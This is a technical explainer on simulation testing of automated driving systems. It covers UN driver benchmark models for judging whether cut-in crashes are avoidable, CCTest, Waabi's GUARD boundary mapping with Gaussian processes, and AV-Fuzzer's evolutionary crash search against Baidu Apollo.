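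Suppose the tested car is travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) and the other car at 54 km/h (15 m/s), so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. The cars are 1.6 metres apart sideways, and the other car drifts over at 1 m/s. The table shows what the simulated driver does in two versions of this cut-in, which differ only in the gap when the drift begins.

| Time since the drift began | Simulated driver | Gap, first cut-in | Gap, second cut-in |
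|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | does nothing | 27 m | 20 m |
| 0.375 s | notices the drift | 23.3 m | 16.3 m |
| 0.775 s | sees a danger (TTC 1.9 s or 1.2 s) | 19.3 m | 12.3 m |
| 1.525 s | starts to brake | 11.8 m | 4.8 m |
| 2.125 s | reaches full braking | 6.2 m | collision at 2.03 s |
| 3.14 s | has slowed to the other car's speed | 2.3 m | |

While the braking builds up, the closing speed falls from 10 to 7.7 m/s and the gap shrinks by 5.5 metres. Removing the remaining 7.7 m/s takes another 7.7² / (2 × 7.6), or 3.9 metres. The driver therefore needs about 9.5 metres from the moment the brakes start to work. In the first cut-in the driver has 11.8 metres, so the collision is preventable. In the second the driver has only 4.8 metres and hits the other car with a speed difference of 30 km/h, so the collision is unpreventable.

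The line between the two lies at 15.25 metres (the distance lost before braking) plus 9.5, or 24.7 metres.

### What a crash on each side of the line tells

The simulated driver avoids a crash when a vehicle cuts in at 27 metres, but not at 20 metres. An ADS that crashes at 27 metres has therefore done worse than the driver, while a crash at 20 metres does not show whether the ADS is good or bad. Counting such unavoidable crashes as failures would reject sound systems. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes the conflict between the need to push a system to its limits and the need not to fail it for a crash it could not avoid.

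"Unpreventable" here means unpreventable for the modelled driver, so some of these collisions are still physically avoidable. An ADS that braked just as hard but started 0.3 seconds after the drift began would need a gap of only 12.5 metres. The regulation acknowledges that an ADS may prevent some of these collisions, and its binding text, which is stricter than the guidance, requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. A crash at 20 metres is therefore not automatically excused, but the authority would need something other than the driver model to show that the ADS could have avoided it. A pass at 20 metres is good evidence of fast reactions. Even well below 12.5 metres, the impact speed gives some information about how the system behaves in a crash it cannot avoid.

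Runs near the line are most informative when engineers compare two versions. Suppose a new release starts braking 0.2 seconds later than the old one, and this moves its line by 2 metres. If the sweep draws gaps uniformly between 5 and 60 metres, only about 4% of the runs fall in the strip where only one release crashes.

### A second driver moves the line

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre objected to Japan's proposal for an attentive-driver model. Ciuffo, who presented the objections, called the method transparent and simple but said that nobody had properly validated its results, it was hard to extend to other situations, its attentive driver was not very representative, and it gave no extra safety from better technology. He also pointed out that the model defines the conditions in which nobody should test an ADS, because an attentive human would crash there. An error in the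 model would therefore remove the tests that could expose a weak system.

The regulation now includes a second driver model, with open code from the Joint Research Centre. The first model either does nothing or brakes as hard as it can, and an industry proposal called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has the same on-or-off response. The second model can brake gently in advance. It calculates two scores between 0 and 1 as soon as the other car moves towards its lane and the two paths look likely to meet.

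The proactive score allows for the possibility that the other car will brake hard after cutting in. It compares the current gap with two distances. For the cars in the example, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, these are:

safe distance = 25 × 0.75 + 25²/(2 × 4) − 15²/(2 × 7) + 2 ≈ 83 m

unsafe distance = 25 × 0.75 + 25²/(2 × 6) − 15²/(2 × 7) ≈ 55 m

Here 4 m/s² is comfortable braking, 6 m/s² is the model's maximum braking, 7 m/s² is the maximum braking assumed for the other car, and 2 metres is the target gap at standstill. The model subtracts the 2 metres from the current gap, then assigns a score of 0 if the result is above the safe distance and 1 if it is below the unsafe distance. It multiplies the score by 4 m/s² to get its braking.

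The critical score is instead based on the other car holding its speed. The tested car closes 7.5 metres of the gap while it reacts, then needs another 12.5 metres with comfortable braking (4 m/s²) or 8.3 metres with its hardest braking (6 m/s²). As the gap shrinks from 20 to 15.8 metres, the critical score therefore rises from 0 to 1, and the braking rises from 4 to 6 m/s².

In the 20-metre cut-in, this driver avoids the collision. It is already braking after 0.75 seconds, while the first driver is still judging the risk. For a tested car at 90 km/h, with the same sideways movement, the two models give the following lines.

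| Closing speed | Smallest gap the first driver survives | Smallest gap the second driver survives |
|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 10.7 m | 7.0 m |
| 36 km/h | 24.7 m | 18.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 37.9 m | 29.7 m |

At a closing speed of 36 km/h, every cut-in with a gap between 18.1 and 24.7 metres is unpreventable according to one model and preventable according to the other. The driver in the second model gains 7.75 metres by braking earlier and loses about 1.2 metres by braking less hard. The regulation allows "guidance" from either model and does not rank them, so whether an ADS that crashes in this range has failed depends on which model the assessor picks.

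### Too lenient or too strict

One argument that the first driver is too lenient concerns its 2-second rule. When the closing speed is above about 57 km/h, a driver who sees no danger until the TTC falls to 2 seconds cannot brake in time, even with the stronger of the model's two braking values. It would hit even a car that cut in 150 metres ahead. This hardly mattered while the regulation only covered speeds up to 60 km/h. But for a vehicle travelling at 130 km/h, a car cutting in at 70 km/h is slow enough to cause the problem, and the model, read literally, would classify an easily avoidable crash as unpreventable.

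*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* compares both models with real drivers. It simulates how each model would have handled 38 cut-in near-crashes from the SHRP2 study's recordings of everyday driving. One model, which must be the first given the arithmetic above, generally braked later than the people had and crashed in three of the cases. The paper concludes that this model does not behave like the competent and careful driver it should represent, that the other seems overly careful, and that both need substantial improvement before they belong in a regulation.

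The three crashes are weaker evidence against the model than the late braking, which appears across the sample. Human drivers avoid a collision in every near-crash, by definition, so no model could have beaten their record of zero crashes in this sample. A fair comparison of crash rates would also need the cut-ins that ended in a collision.

Under its formulas, the second driver brakes at 4 m/s² when a car cuts in 56 metres ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s, although 0.9 m/s² would be enough. A real car that drove like this would annoy its passengers and surprise the traffic behind it. But the extra braking has little effect on the line between avoidable and unavoidable collisions, because both drivers avoid a collision at 56 metres anyway. The standard is strict because the second driver starts reacting at the first sideways movement, without waiting to see whether the other car is only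 wandering. An ADS built to match it at short gaps would have to react to movements that often don't lead to a cut-in, or be good at predicting which ones will.

Neither model determines how careful a driver the law should require. A lenient model allows an ADS to crash where an alert person would not, while a strict one may lead manufacturers to build vehicles that brake needlessly. The near-crash study proposes checking any model against human behaviour on several safety measures, in each type of scenario where the model will be used.

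### CCTest: the hardest conflict that still has a way out

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) presents a method, critical configuration testing (CCTest), that calculates from the car's braking and acceleration whether a safe manoeuvre exists, rather than comparing the ADS with a human driver. The paper argues that showing an ADS to be better than human drivers may overlook cases in which a person would succeed and the ADS fails. A case-by-case comparison like the UN's should catch these cases, but only if the simulated driver is at least as good as the person.

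Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, applied it to merging, changing lanes, crossing a road with priority traffic, and crossing at traffic lights. Take the priority crossing. The tested car travels at speed v and is x metres from the area where the paths cross, which is c metres long. Another car approaches that area at the speed limit V from y metres away, and a stationary car blocks the road z metres beyond it. The tested car has two safe options:

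- It can stop before the crossing if its braking distance from speed v is no more than x.
- It can go first if V × (the time it needs to accelerate across x + c metres) is no more than y, and if it can then brake to a standstill within z metres.

The hardest test that still allows the car to go first uses the smallest y and z that satisfy the second condition. CCTest starts there, varies both distances in steps, and adds tests where the car's choice changes from waiting to going. Because the car can always stop and wait, any collision in which it drives into the other car is avoidable.

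The four systems were end-to-end autopilots, in which a neural network turns sensor data into a path or directly into control commands. They ran in the CARLA simulator, and the researchers repeated each test five times because CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same situation.

| | InterFuser | MILE | Transfuser | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 18 km/h | 23 km/h | 14 km/h | 23 km/h |
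| Merging | collisions around the switch from waiting to going | collisions around the switch | some runs left the road | collisions around the switch; some runs left the road |
| Changing lanes | collisions at many gaps | never changed lanes | never changed lanes | never changed lanes |
| Priority crossing | entered while the other car was there | entered while the other car was there | entered while the other car was there | mostly turned off its route |
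| Traffic lights | mostly passed | mostly passed | always stopped | too slow to clear the junction, or turned off its route |

MILE's merges from a standstill show how narrow the informative range can be. With the approaching car 7.5 metres away or closer, MILE waited. At 12.5 metres or more, it merged safely. At 10 metres, whenever it had room to move, it pulled out and hit the other car in all five runs. A sweep in steps of 7.5 metres would have tested 7.5 and 15 metres and missed these collisions.

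InterFuser was less consistent. Five runs of one merging test produced four different outcomes, including a safe merge, a safe wait and a collision. Li and colleagues found that this variation was greatest around the switch from waiting to going, so the runs near that switch are also the ones that need repeating.

All four autopilots failed at least one test after passing a harder one of the same type. Searching only for the hardest test a system can pass, and counting every easier one as safe, would miss these failures.

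Four older autopilots built from separate modules (Apollo, Autoware and the ones supplied with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators) also had collisions and broke traffic rules in CCTest. But three of them could give way safely at the priority crossing, which none of the end-to-end systems could do.

Li and colleagues also ran the end-to-end systems on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that scores long drives. InterFuser came first in all four sets of routes. The benchmark halves the score for each collision with a pedestrian, whether or not the car could have avoided it. In one set, MILE had a collision in 55 of the 116 tests in which a pedestrian steps out, and the score does not show how many of those it could have avoided.

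CCTest can also miss faults. InterFuser and MILE did well in the traffic-light tests, which began just as the light turned from green to yellow. When the researchers showed them a light that was already red, both drove through it. They had passed most of the tests because they ignored traffic lights, and an ordinary, easy test exposed this. The low top speeds may also hide faults that appear only in faster traffic.

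The line in CCTest also depends on the car under test, because CCTest uses each autopilot's own measured braking and acceleration. An autopilot with weak brakes or slow acceleration therefore gets an easier test. Transfuser, for example, has a top speed of 4 m/s and had 5 seconds to clear a 20-metre junction, so it could never safely go first and stopping was always right. The UN's driver models hold every car to the same braking and reaction times. A regulator that adopted CCTest would also have to set a minimum performance.

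In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), practitioners at a car manufacturer rated CCTest highly valuable because differences between systems are clearest near the safety limit.

### When a simulated run counts as evidence

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They include a new regulation, No. 185, which covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Manufacturers must submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

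Manufacturers can use simulation as part of that evidence, but they must show that it is credible. UN News (2026) describes the requirement as "strict credibility criteria" for test environments, including virtual ones. A parallel global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires track and real-world testing as well as virtual testing. Draft guidance on both texts, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), explains the requirements with examples and includes frameworks for judging a simulation's credibility.

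The cut-in example shows roughly how accurate the simulator must be. If it leaves out 0.1 seconds of sensor delay, the line between crashes and passes moves by 1 metre. If it lets the car brake at 7.6 m/s² when the real one manages 6.5, the line moves by another 1.1 metres. Either error can turn a crash into a pass, but only in runs close to the line. A manufacturer that checks its simulator against track tests of only comfortable cut-ins, with gaps of 40 or 50 metres, would see passes in both and miss the two errors unless it also compared the safety margins.

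## Waabi's method for mapping safe and unsafe parameter regions

A short calculation gives the gap at which a cut-in collision becomes unavoidable for the UN's simulated driver. No such formula can be written for a real ADS, so engineers have to find its performance boundary by simulation. Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, has published a method for this called GUARD. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) describes how GUARD divides a scenario's parameter space into a safe region, an unsafe region and an unknown region, where the runs so far do not show whether the ADS is safe.

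Older methods cut each parameter's range into bins and assume that every combination in a bin has the same result. GUARD has no bins. It predicts the safety margin at every point of the continuous space, in a loop:

1. Simulate a first batch of runs spread across the space.
2. Fit a surrogate model to their safety margins.
3. Find the combination whose verdict is most in doubt.
4. Simulate it, update the model with the result, and go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

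### Predicting runs that nobody has simulated

GUARD's surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted margin and an uncertainty for any untested combination. It relies on a kernel, a formula for how similar the results of two combinations should be. The predicted mean μ and the uncertainty σ (a standard deviation) are:

μ(θ) = k(θ, X)ᵀ (K + ε²I)⁻¹ Y

σ²(θ) = k(θ, θ) − k(θ, X)ᵀ (K + ε²I)⁻¹ k(θ, X)

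Here θ is the untested combination, X the list of simulated combinations and Y their margins. The kernel k measures similarity, with k(θ, X) giving the similarity between θ and each simulated run, and the matrix K giving the similarities among the simulated runs. The term ε allows for noise in the results, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the margins in Y. The uncertainty is small close to simulated runs and grows with distance from them.

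Suppose, for example, that in one simulated run a car cut in 30 metres ahead of a vehicle, which had 2 metres more clearance than it needed. Suppose also that the results contain no noise, and that the model predicts a margin of 0, give or take 2 metres, before any run. If the kernel sets the correlation between the simulated run and an untested one at ρ, the formulas reduce to μ = 2ρ and σ = 2√(1 − ρ²). For a gap of 32 metres, with a correlation of 0.9, the model predicts a margin of 1.8 metres with an uncertainty of 0.87 metres. For a gap of 41 metres, with a correlation of 0.2, it predicts a margin of 0.4 metres with an uncertainty of 1.96 metres. An engineer would expect the longer gap to be safer, but the model predicts a smaller margin there because it contains no knowledge of driving and its only result is from a gap far from 41 metres.

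The next formula turns the prediction into a probability of passing:

P(pass) = Φ((μ − γ)/σ)

γ is the smallest margin that counts as a pass, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With γ at 0, the vehicle passes with a probability of 98% at 32 metres and 58% at 41 metres. GUARD labels a combination safe if the probability of passing is at least α, unsafe if the probability of failing is at least α, and unknown otherwise. Tu and colleagues set α at 0.7, which makes 32 metres safe and 41 metres unknown. A higher α enlarges the unknown region and makes the remaining labels more reliable. (The pseudocode in their paper swaps the two probabilities, but the equations in the text have them the right way round.)

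With several parameters, GUARD first rescales every range to run from 0 to 1, because a speed might vary by 10 m/s and a road's curvature by 0.004. Each parameter has its own kernel, with a length scale that sets how far the parameter can change before a result tells us little about the new value. GUARD multiplies these kernels together, so two combinations with a correlation of 0.9 along each of five parameters have an overall correlation of 0.59. It sets the length scales to the values that make the observed margins most probable.

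### Choosing the next run

GUARD selects runs with a rule called straddle. It gives each candidate a score and simulates the one with the highest:

score = βσ − |μ − γ|

The first term favours combinations whose predicted margin is uncertain, the second favours those whose predicted margin is close to the threshold, and the weight β sets the balance between them. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) gives the rule's original weight as 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. GUARD uses 0.5. The table compares the two weights for three candidate runs, with the threshold at 0.

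| Candidate | μ | σ | Probability of passing | Score with β = 1.96 | Score with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | over 99.9% | −2.0 | −2.75 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 66% | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.2 | 89% | 0.9 | −0.9 |

Neither rule selects A, which passes comfortably. The original weight ranks C narrowly above B, because C's margin could still turn out to be negative. GUARD's weight ranks B first, which lies almost on the boundary.

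GUARD's β of 0.5 fits its probability threshold. With β = 0.5, the score is positive when the probability of passing is between 31% and 69%, which is almost exactly the unknown region at α = 0.7. With β = 1.96, the score is positive from 2.5% to 97.5%. A team that wanted 95% confidence in its labels would have good reason to choose a larger β than GUARD's.

A small weight also makes the search more likely to miss a separate unsafe region. GUARD reduces this risk by choosing its first 200 runs based only on uncertainty. After that, it scores 600 random candidates for each new run, adjusts the best 30 to raise their scores, and simulates the one with the highest score. These calculations take little time compared with a simulation.

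### Ten scenarios with 1,000 runs each

Tu and colleagues tested GUARD on ten logical scenarios that testing engineers had designed from US government guidelines. The scenarios included cut-ins from the next lane and from the hard shoulder, a braking lead vehicle, lane changes and several kinds of merging. Each had five continuous parameters. Some road users followed scripted manoeuvres, and a standard car-following model controlled the background traffic. The system under test was a motion planner, so the results do not cover perception. A run passed if the vehicle stayed at least 1 metre from everything else.

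GUARD and five other methods each had 1,000 runs per scenario, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times. To judge the resulting maps, they compared the labels with the true results at 20,000 random points. They used four measures:

- Coverage is the share of the parameter space that a method labels safe or unsafe.
- Error recall is the share of the truly failing space that it labels unsafe.
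- The false positive rate is the share of the space labelled safe that actually fails.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures for the labelled space, the share of true passes labelled safe and the share of true failures labelled unsafe.

| Method | Coverage | Error recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 4 values per parameter | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% | 62.3% |
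| Pairwise sampling | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% | 60.3% |
| Three-way sampling | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% | 59.7% |
| HiddenGems (boundary search over bins) | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% | 66.2% |
| Conformal inference (bins of varying size) | 89.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% | 61.8% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% | 84.2% |

GUARD more than doubled the share of failures found and cut the false positive rate by almost two thirds compared with the next best method. Its advantage depended on varying many parameters. When the researchers fixed all but one or two, the older methods could use narrow bins and did well. The comparison puts pairwise and three-way sampling at a disadvantage, since engineers use them to expose faults and not to label combinations they haven't run.

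GUARD's map is still far from good enough to certify a vehicle. About 6% of the region it labelled safe was unsafe. It also missed 41% of the failing space. The averages imply that it labelled roughly 25% of the failing space safe and left 16% unknown.

The researchers also used GUARD to compare the planner with a more aggressive version. GUARD labelled 24.0% of the parameter space unsafe for the aggressive version, up from 18.5% for the original, and 66.9% safe, down from 69.8%. These differences are about as large as GUARD's errors, although errors common to both maps would partly cancel out. The maps are more useful for showing where the aggressive version does worse. An engineer can pick a point that only the original passes and simulate it. In one such run, a truck changed lanes while other vehicles were merging from a ramp, and only the aggressive version crashed.

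### What the coverage figure depends on

A coverage of 94.3% means that the model was confident enough to label 94.3% of the chosen parameter space. Coverage does not measure whether those labels are right or how much of real traffic the space contains.

GUARD's labels depend first on the assumption that the planner's performance changes smoothly as the parameters change. In five dimensions, 1,000 runs are about as sparse as a grid with four values per parameter, so GUARD infers most of its map from distant runs. If the planner fails only in a region that spans a tenth of each parameter's range, that region takes up 0.001% of the space, and 1,000 random runs have a 1% chance of hitting it. If the runs around it pass comfortably, GUARD will label the region safe and count it as covered.

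The experiment was unlikely to reveal such a pocket, because on average only 0.2 of the 20,000 check points would fall inside it. The "true" results were also partly estimates. To save computing time, Tu and colleagues simulated each scenario on a fine grid and interpolated between the grid points, which removes any pocket narrower than the grid spacing. GUARD was therefore tested on results that vary more smoothly than those a real planner may produce.

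A related weakness is that the uncertainty formula does not contain the observed margins Y, so once GUARD has fixed the kernel, the uncertainty depends only on which parameter values were run. Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios*, explain why this is a poor fit for driving. A typical kernel treats cut-ins 10 and 8 seconds ahead as just as similar as cut-ins 3 and 1 seconds ahead, although the first two differ little and the last two can differ greatly.

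The choice of kernel also changes the map. When Tu and colleagues added the five kernels instead of multiplying them, the false positive rate rose from 5.9% to 21.0% and error recall fell from 58.9% to 23.6%. Coverage alone would hardly have revealed the difference, since it was still 90.4%. A sum models each parameter's effect separately, so it cannot represent a crash that needs both a high speed and a short gap.

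Coverage depends on the chosen parameter ranges, just as a failure rate does. Extending the gap in a cut-in scenario to 200 metres adds mostly easy passes, which raises coverage. GUARD also handles only a single safety measure and only continuous parameters, so a scenario with zero to three cyclists and three possible pedestrian behaviours would need twelve separate maps, one for each combination.

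A tester can check the labels with new runs. If 300 random parameter combinations from the region labelled safe all pass, the true failure rate there is probably below 1%. At GUARD's average false positive rate, about 18 of the 300 would fail.

### Why a search for the worst crash chooses other runs

Bayesian optimisation uses the same kind of surrogate to look for the worst result. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, has a predicted margin of −4 and an uncertainty of 0.5, on a scale where a lower number means a more serious crash. One common rule picks the run with the lowest value of μ − 1.96σ. D scores −5.0 and the next lowest, C, scores −0.9, so the rule picks D. Under the straddle rule, D scores −3.0 and ranks last, because it will almost certainly fail and simulating it would hardly move the boundary.

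Winkelmann and colleagues point out that a search for failures only needs the surrogate to rank candidates correctly, while a boundary search needs it to predict accurately over a larger part of the space.

Tu and colleagues found little difference when they replaced straddle with three worst-case rules in GUARD's scenarios. Balanced accuracy fell from 84.2% to between 82.2% and 83.4%, which is within the variation between repeated trials. Error recall fell more, from 58.9% to between 49.0% and 52.4%. They suspect the rules performed similarly because the unsafe regions were so small that even the worst crashes lay close to the boundary. Most of GUARD's lead over the older methods therefore seems to come from replacing bins with a continuous model.

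A worst-case search can also get stuck. Awasthi and colleagues compared two selection rules on their motion planner, which either left the road or found no solution. The first, probability of improvement, picks the run most likely to beat the worst result so far:

PI = Φ((μ − y⁺ − ξ)/σ)

Here a higher number means a more dangerous run, y⁺ is the worst result so far, and ξ is a small margin that encourages exploration. The second rule, Thompson sampling, draws a random function that fits the runs so far and simulates the point where that function is highest. Because the draw is random, some runs continue to test unexplored areas.

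With three parameters and the vehicle's sideways displacement as the measure, probability of improvement found only one of the two kinds of failure in five of ten trials. Thompson sampling found both in every trial. The measure was part of the problem. When the planner found no solution, the simulator recorded no movement and the displacement stayed at its normal starting value of 1.75 metres, so the surrogate counted these failures as passes by a wide margin.

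With six parameters, even Thompson sampling needed 472 runs in one trial to find the second kind of failure. Alternating between displacement and the planner's solution status made the search faster and more consistent. However, the researchers knew from their full sweep that there were two kinds of failure, and they stopped the search once it had found both. A team testing a new system doesn't know how many kinds there are, so it can't use that stopping rule.

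Some searches combine the two aims. *Virtual testing of ADAS in a statistically defined operational design domain*, a student project by Mořkovský at Brno University of Technology, tested a camera-based emergency brake with three search rules, one each for finding uncertainty, the boundary and likely failures. Using all three reduces the risk of relying on a single rule.

### Other surrogates and their errors

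Researchers had used Gaussian processes to map a vehicle's performance boundary before GUARD. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles using Gaussian Process* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019) proposed a version that predicts a class, such as safe or unsafe, instead of a margin. Two years later, *Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes* applied the idea to a pedestrian stepping onto the road and then searched for the most critical cases on the boundary.

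Winkelmann and colleagues made the broadest early comparison of surrogates. They simulated emergency braking, following another car, lane keeping and parking, with 5 to 20 parameters, and compared four models:

- a Gaussian process
- a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several in layers
- extra-trees, which averages many simple decision trees
- a Bayesian neural network, which gives an uncertainty with each prediction.

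When trained on evenly spread runs, the neural network made the best overall predictions in three of the four scenarios, but every model predicted critical (dangerous) cases badly. In the parking scenario, only about 10 of the 10,000 training runs were critical, so the models had few examples to learn from. The researchers then chose runs whose predicted probability of a critical result was closest to 50%. On critical cases, the worst model trained on these runs often beat the best model trained on evenly spread ones.

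That result may differ from GUARD's, where the selection rule made little difference, because the studies made different comparisons. Tu and colleagues compared targeted rules with each other, while Winkelmann and colleagues compared a targeted rule with an even spread. Failures were also much more common in GUARD's scenarios. Almost any sensible selection will include plenty of failures when about one run in five fails, but an even spread will miss nearly all of them when the rate is one in a thousand.

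The remaining errors matter for safety. Three of the models could find 90% of the critical cases while flagging a group in which such cases were at least 100 times as common as in the whole parameter space. To find the last 10%, a tester sometimes had to flag so many runs that the model was no better than chance. The predicted probabilities were also often overconfident in the cases that mattered, so Winkelmann and colleagues advise caution with any risk figure from a surrogate.

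In the lane-keeping scenario, the controller occasionally became unstable, and the neural network treated these rare events as noise. The trees gave relatively reliable probabilities but weaker predictions. The Gaussian process was seldom the best model, but it rarely made large errors. It took about two minutes to train on 10,000 runs, compared with almost half an hour for the neural network. Winkelmann and colleagues recommend flexible models such as neural networks early in development, when runs require few resources, and Gaussian processes for later validation.

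Companies sell similar methods. Applied Intuition's *A Computationally Efficient, Machine Learning-Based Approach to Identify Failure Cases for AV* (2021) describes an automatic sampler in the company's simulation software. The sampler approximates how time to collision (TTC) depends on the parameters and concentrates runs where a failure or near-failure seems likely. The company says this can save up to 90% of simulation costs, but the post describes no experiment to support this figure. The company also says that the sampler works best when the response is well behaved and fully deterministic, and that engineers can rarely tell in advance which sampling technique will suit a scenario.

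Another industry figure comes from Project Certus, which includes the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA and the carmaker Polestar. *Sharper Testing Delivers Better AV Performance*, a Mobility Engineering article by HORIBA MIRA's technical sales lead, reports a "confidence rating" of 77% after 550 runs aimed at uncertain areas, compared with 56% after 2,500 spread-out runs. The article doesn't explain how the project calculates the rating. If the rating comes from the surrogate's own uncertainty, targeting uncertain areas will raise it quickly whether or not the surrogate's predictions are right.

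A surrogate can also replace runs. *SimFusion* (2026), a study of combining simulators that need different amounts of compute, compares its method with one that simulates a scenario only if the surrogate's prediction interval includes both a pass and a fail. This skips the most runs where the surrogate is confident, so no new runs there can reveal that the confidence was misplaced.

### Boundaries that jump and runs that do not repeat

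Work from late 2026 addresses two of GUARD's assumptions: that the safety margin changes smoothly, and that a single number can describe a run.

The margin can jump when a vehicle switches from one decision to another. The autopilot MILE, for example, waited when an approaching car was 7.5 metres away but pulled out and hit it at 10 metres. If it kept 4 metres clear while waiting and the required distance were 1 metre, its margin would fall from 3 to −1 somewhere between the two runs, possibly without ever equalling 0. A straight line through the two results crosses 0 at 9.4 metres, but the switch could lie anywhere between 7.5 and 10. A Gaussian process smooths over the jump in much the same way.

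Betti and colleagues therefore leave out the margin and learn the boundary from passes and failures alone. They use a support vector machine, a model that fits a dividing surface between two groups of points, and spread new runs along that surface. Choosing only the points nearest the surface made the runs cluster in a few places and, on strongly curved boundaries, traced the boundary less accurately than random sampling. They tested their method on mathematical functions and physical models, not on vehicles, and assumed that a repeated run gives the same result. The method's drawback for driving tests is that it treats a near miss the same as an easy pass and can't fit a boundary until at least one run has failed.

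Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, mapped boundaries for seven driving systems in the CARLA simulator. They varied one factor at a time, such as the width of a gap between two parked cars, and ran each width with three traffic seeds. For each system, they estimated two curves, the probability that it tries to drive through and the probability that it gets through without contact. The boundary is the point where a curve crosses 50%, with an uncertainty interval.

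One system, TFv6, usually attempted gaps wider than 2.82 metres (interval 2.59 to 3.06) and could pass cleanly from 2.84 metres, so it mostly attempted only gaps it could pass cleanly. Another, BridgeDrive, attempted every width, even when the parked cars blocked the road completely, but usually passed cleanly only from 2.90 metres. Comparing only their boundaries for clean passes would have made the two systems look almost the same. GUARD's measure, which uses only minimum distance, would instead count a run as successful when the vehicle stopped in front of a passable opening, as TFv6 did in 8 of its 24 runs at passable widths.

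The boundaries found in one scenario did not hold in others. SimLingo, a system that combines vision and language models, could pass through a narrower gap than any other system when the obstacles were a vending machine and street barriers, but it needed the widest gap between the parked cars. Some scenarios also did not divide into one safe side and one unsafe side. When a vending machine and two bins stood beside the road, TFv6 would not drive past them in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing blocked its lane. It passed cleanly every time only when the obstacles stuck out furthest.

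Repeated runs were also inconsistent, as in the CCTest study. Bulat and colleagues ran one combination five times with the same traffic seed and got two different outcomes. The runs were identical until a collision and then diverged. GUARD's formula includes a noise term but assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. Results can vary most near the boundary, where GUARD concentrates its runs. When repeated runs can differ, a map has to show how often the vehicle passes at each point.

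## Evolutionary search for crashes in Baidu Apollo

GUARD's scenarios had five continuous parameters. Traffic in which several cars keep making new decisions needs many more, including discrete ones such as whether to change lanes. Evolutionary search can handle scenarios like these. It simulates a small group of them, called a population, makes altered copies of the most dangerous ones, and repeats this for many generations. This is a form of fuzzing, the software-testing practice of feeding a program large numbers of automatically altered inputs.

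*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) used evolutionary search to look for crashes in Baidu's Apollo. The tool changed the manoeuvres of the surrounding cars while Apollo drove with its full software, from processing simulated camera and lidar data to controlling steering and braking.

### How AV-Fuzzer breeds a dangerous scenario

AV-Fuzzer stores a scenario as a table with a row for each surrounding car and a column for each moment. Each cell holds one manoeuvre: follow the lane, change lanes, or speed up or slow down to a target speed between 0 and 41 m/s (148 km/h). Apollo has no row because it plans its own path.

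During a run, the tool calculates a safety margin four times a second:

safety potential = distance Apollo can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking

The lowest safety potential in the run determines the scenario's fitness score, and a lower value makes the scenario more likely to survive. A negative value means that Apollo can't stop comfortably in the space it has, although harder braking may still prevent a crash.

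To build the next generation, the tool uses three operations:

- **Selection** draws scenarios at random, with better odds for the more dangerous ones. If four scenarios score 10, 20, 30 and 40, the weakest has a 10% chance in each draw and a 34% chance of surviving at least one of four draws. It may still contain a useful manoeuvre.
- **Mutation** replaces one manoeuvre with a random one, with a probability of 0.3.
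- **Crossover** swaps a whole car between two scenarios, with a probability of 0.4.

In a made-up example, Apollo travels at 12 m/s and brakes comfortably at 4 m/s², so it needs 12²/(2 × 4) = 18 metres to stop.

| Stage | Car 1 | Car 2 | Free distance at the worst moment | Safety potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | overtakes, moves in front of Apollo, holds 20 m/s | stays far behind | 40 m | 22 m |
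| Generation 1, after mutation | overtakes, moves in front of Apollo, slows to 5 m/s | stays far behind | 24 m | 6 m |
| Generation 2, after crossover | as in generation 1 | drives beside Apollo | 15 m | −3 m |

In generation 1, Apollo avoids a crash by changing lanes. The new car 2 was harmless in the scenario it came from, but here it blocks that lane change. Mutation alone would have had to change several of the old car's manoeuvres to get the same result.

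AV-Fuzzer starts a local search when a scenario comes this close to a crash. It fills a new population with copies of the scenario, doubles the mutation rate and runs five generations. The local search made the tool find crashes about 1.8 times as fast. If the main search stops improving on the average of its last five generations, AV-Fuzzer restarts it. For the restart, the tool generates 1,000 random scenarios, estimates the cars' trajectories without simulating them, and picks the scenarios that differ most from everything it has tried.

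### What the 13 crashes were

AV-Fuzzer compares its search with random manoeuvres and adaptive stress testing, which trains a program to cause failures. Each method ran for ten hours on a simulated motorway and ten on a simulated city street. A run took 3.6 minutes on average, so ten hours allowed about 170 runs.

| Method | Crashes on the motorway | Crashes in the city | Total in 20 hours | Types of crash in 200 hours |
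|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Random manoeuvres | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

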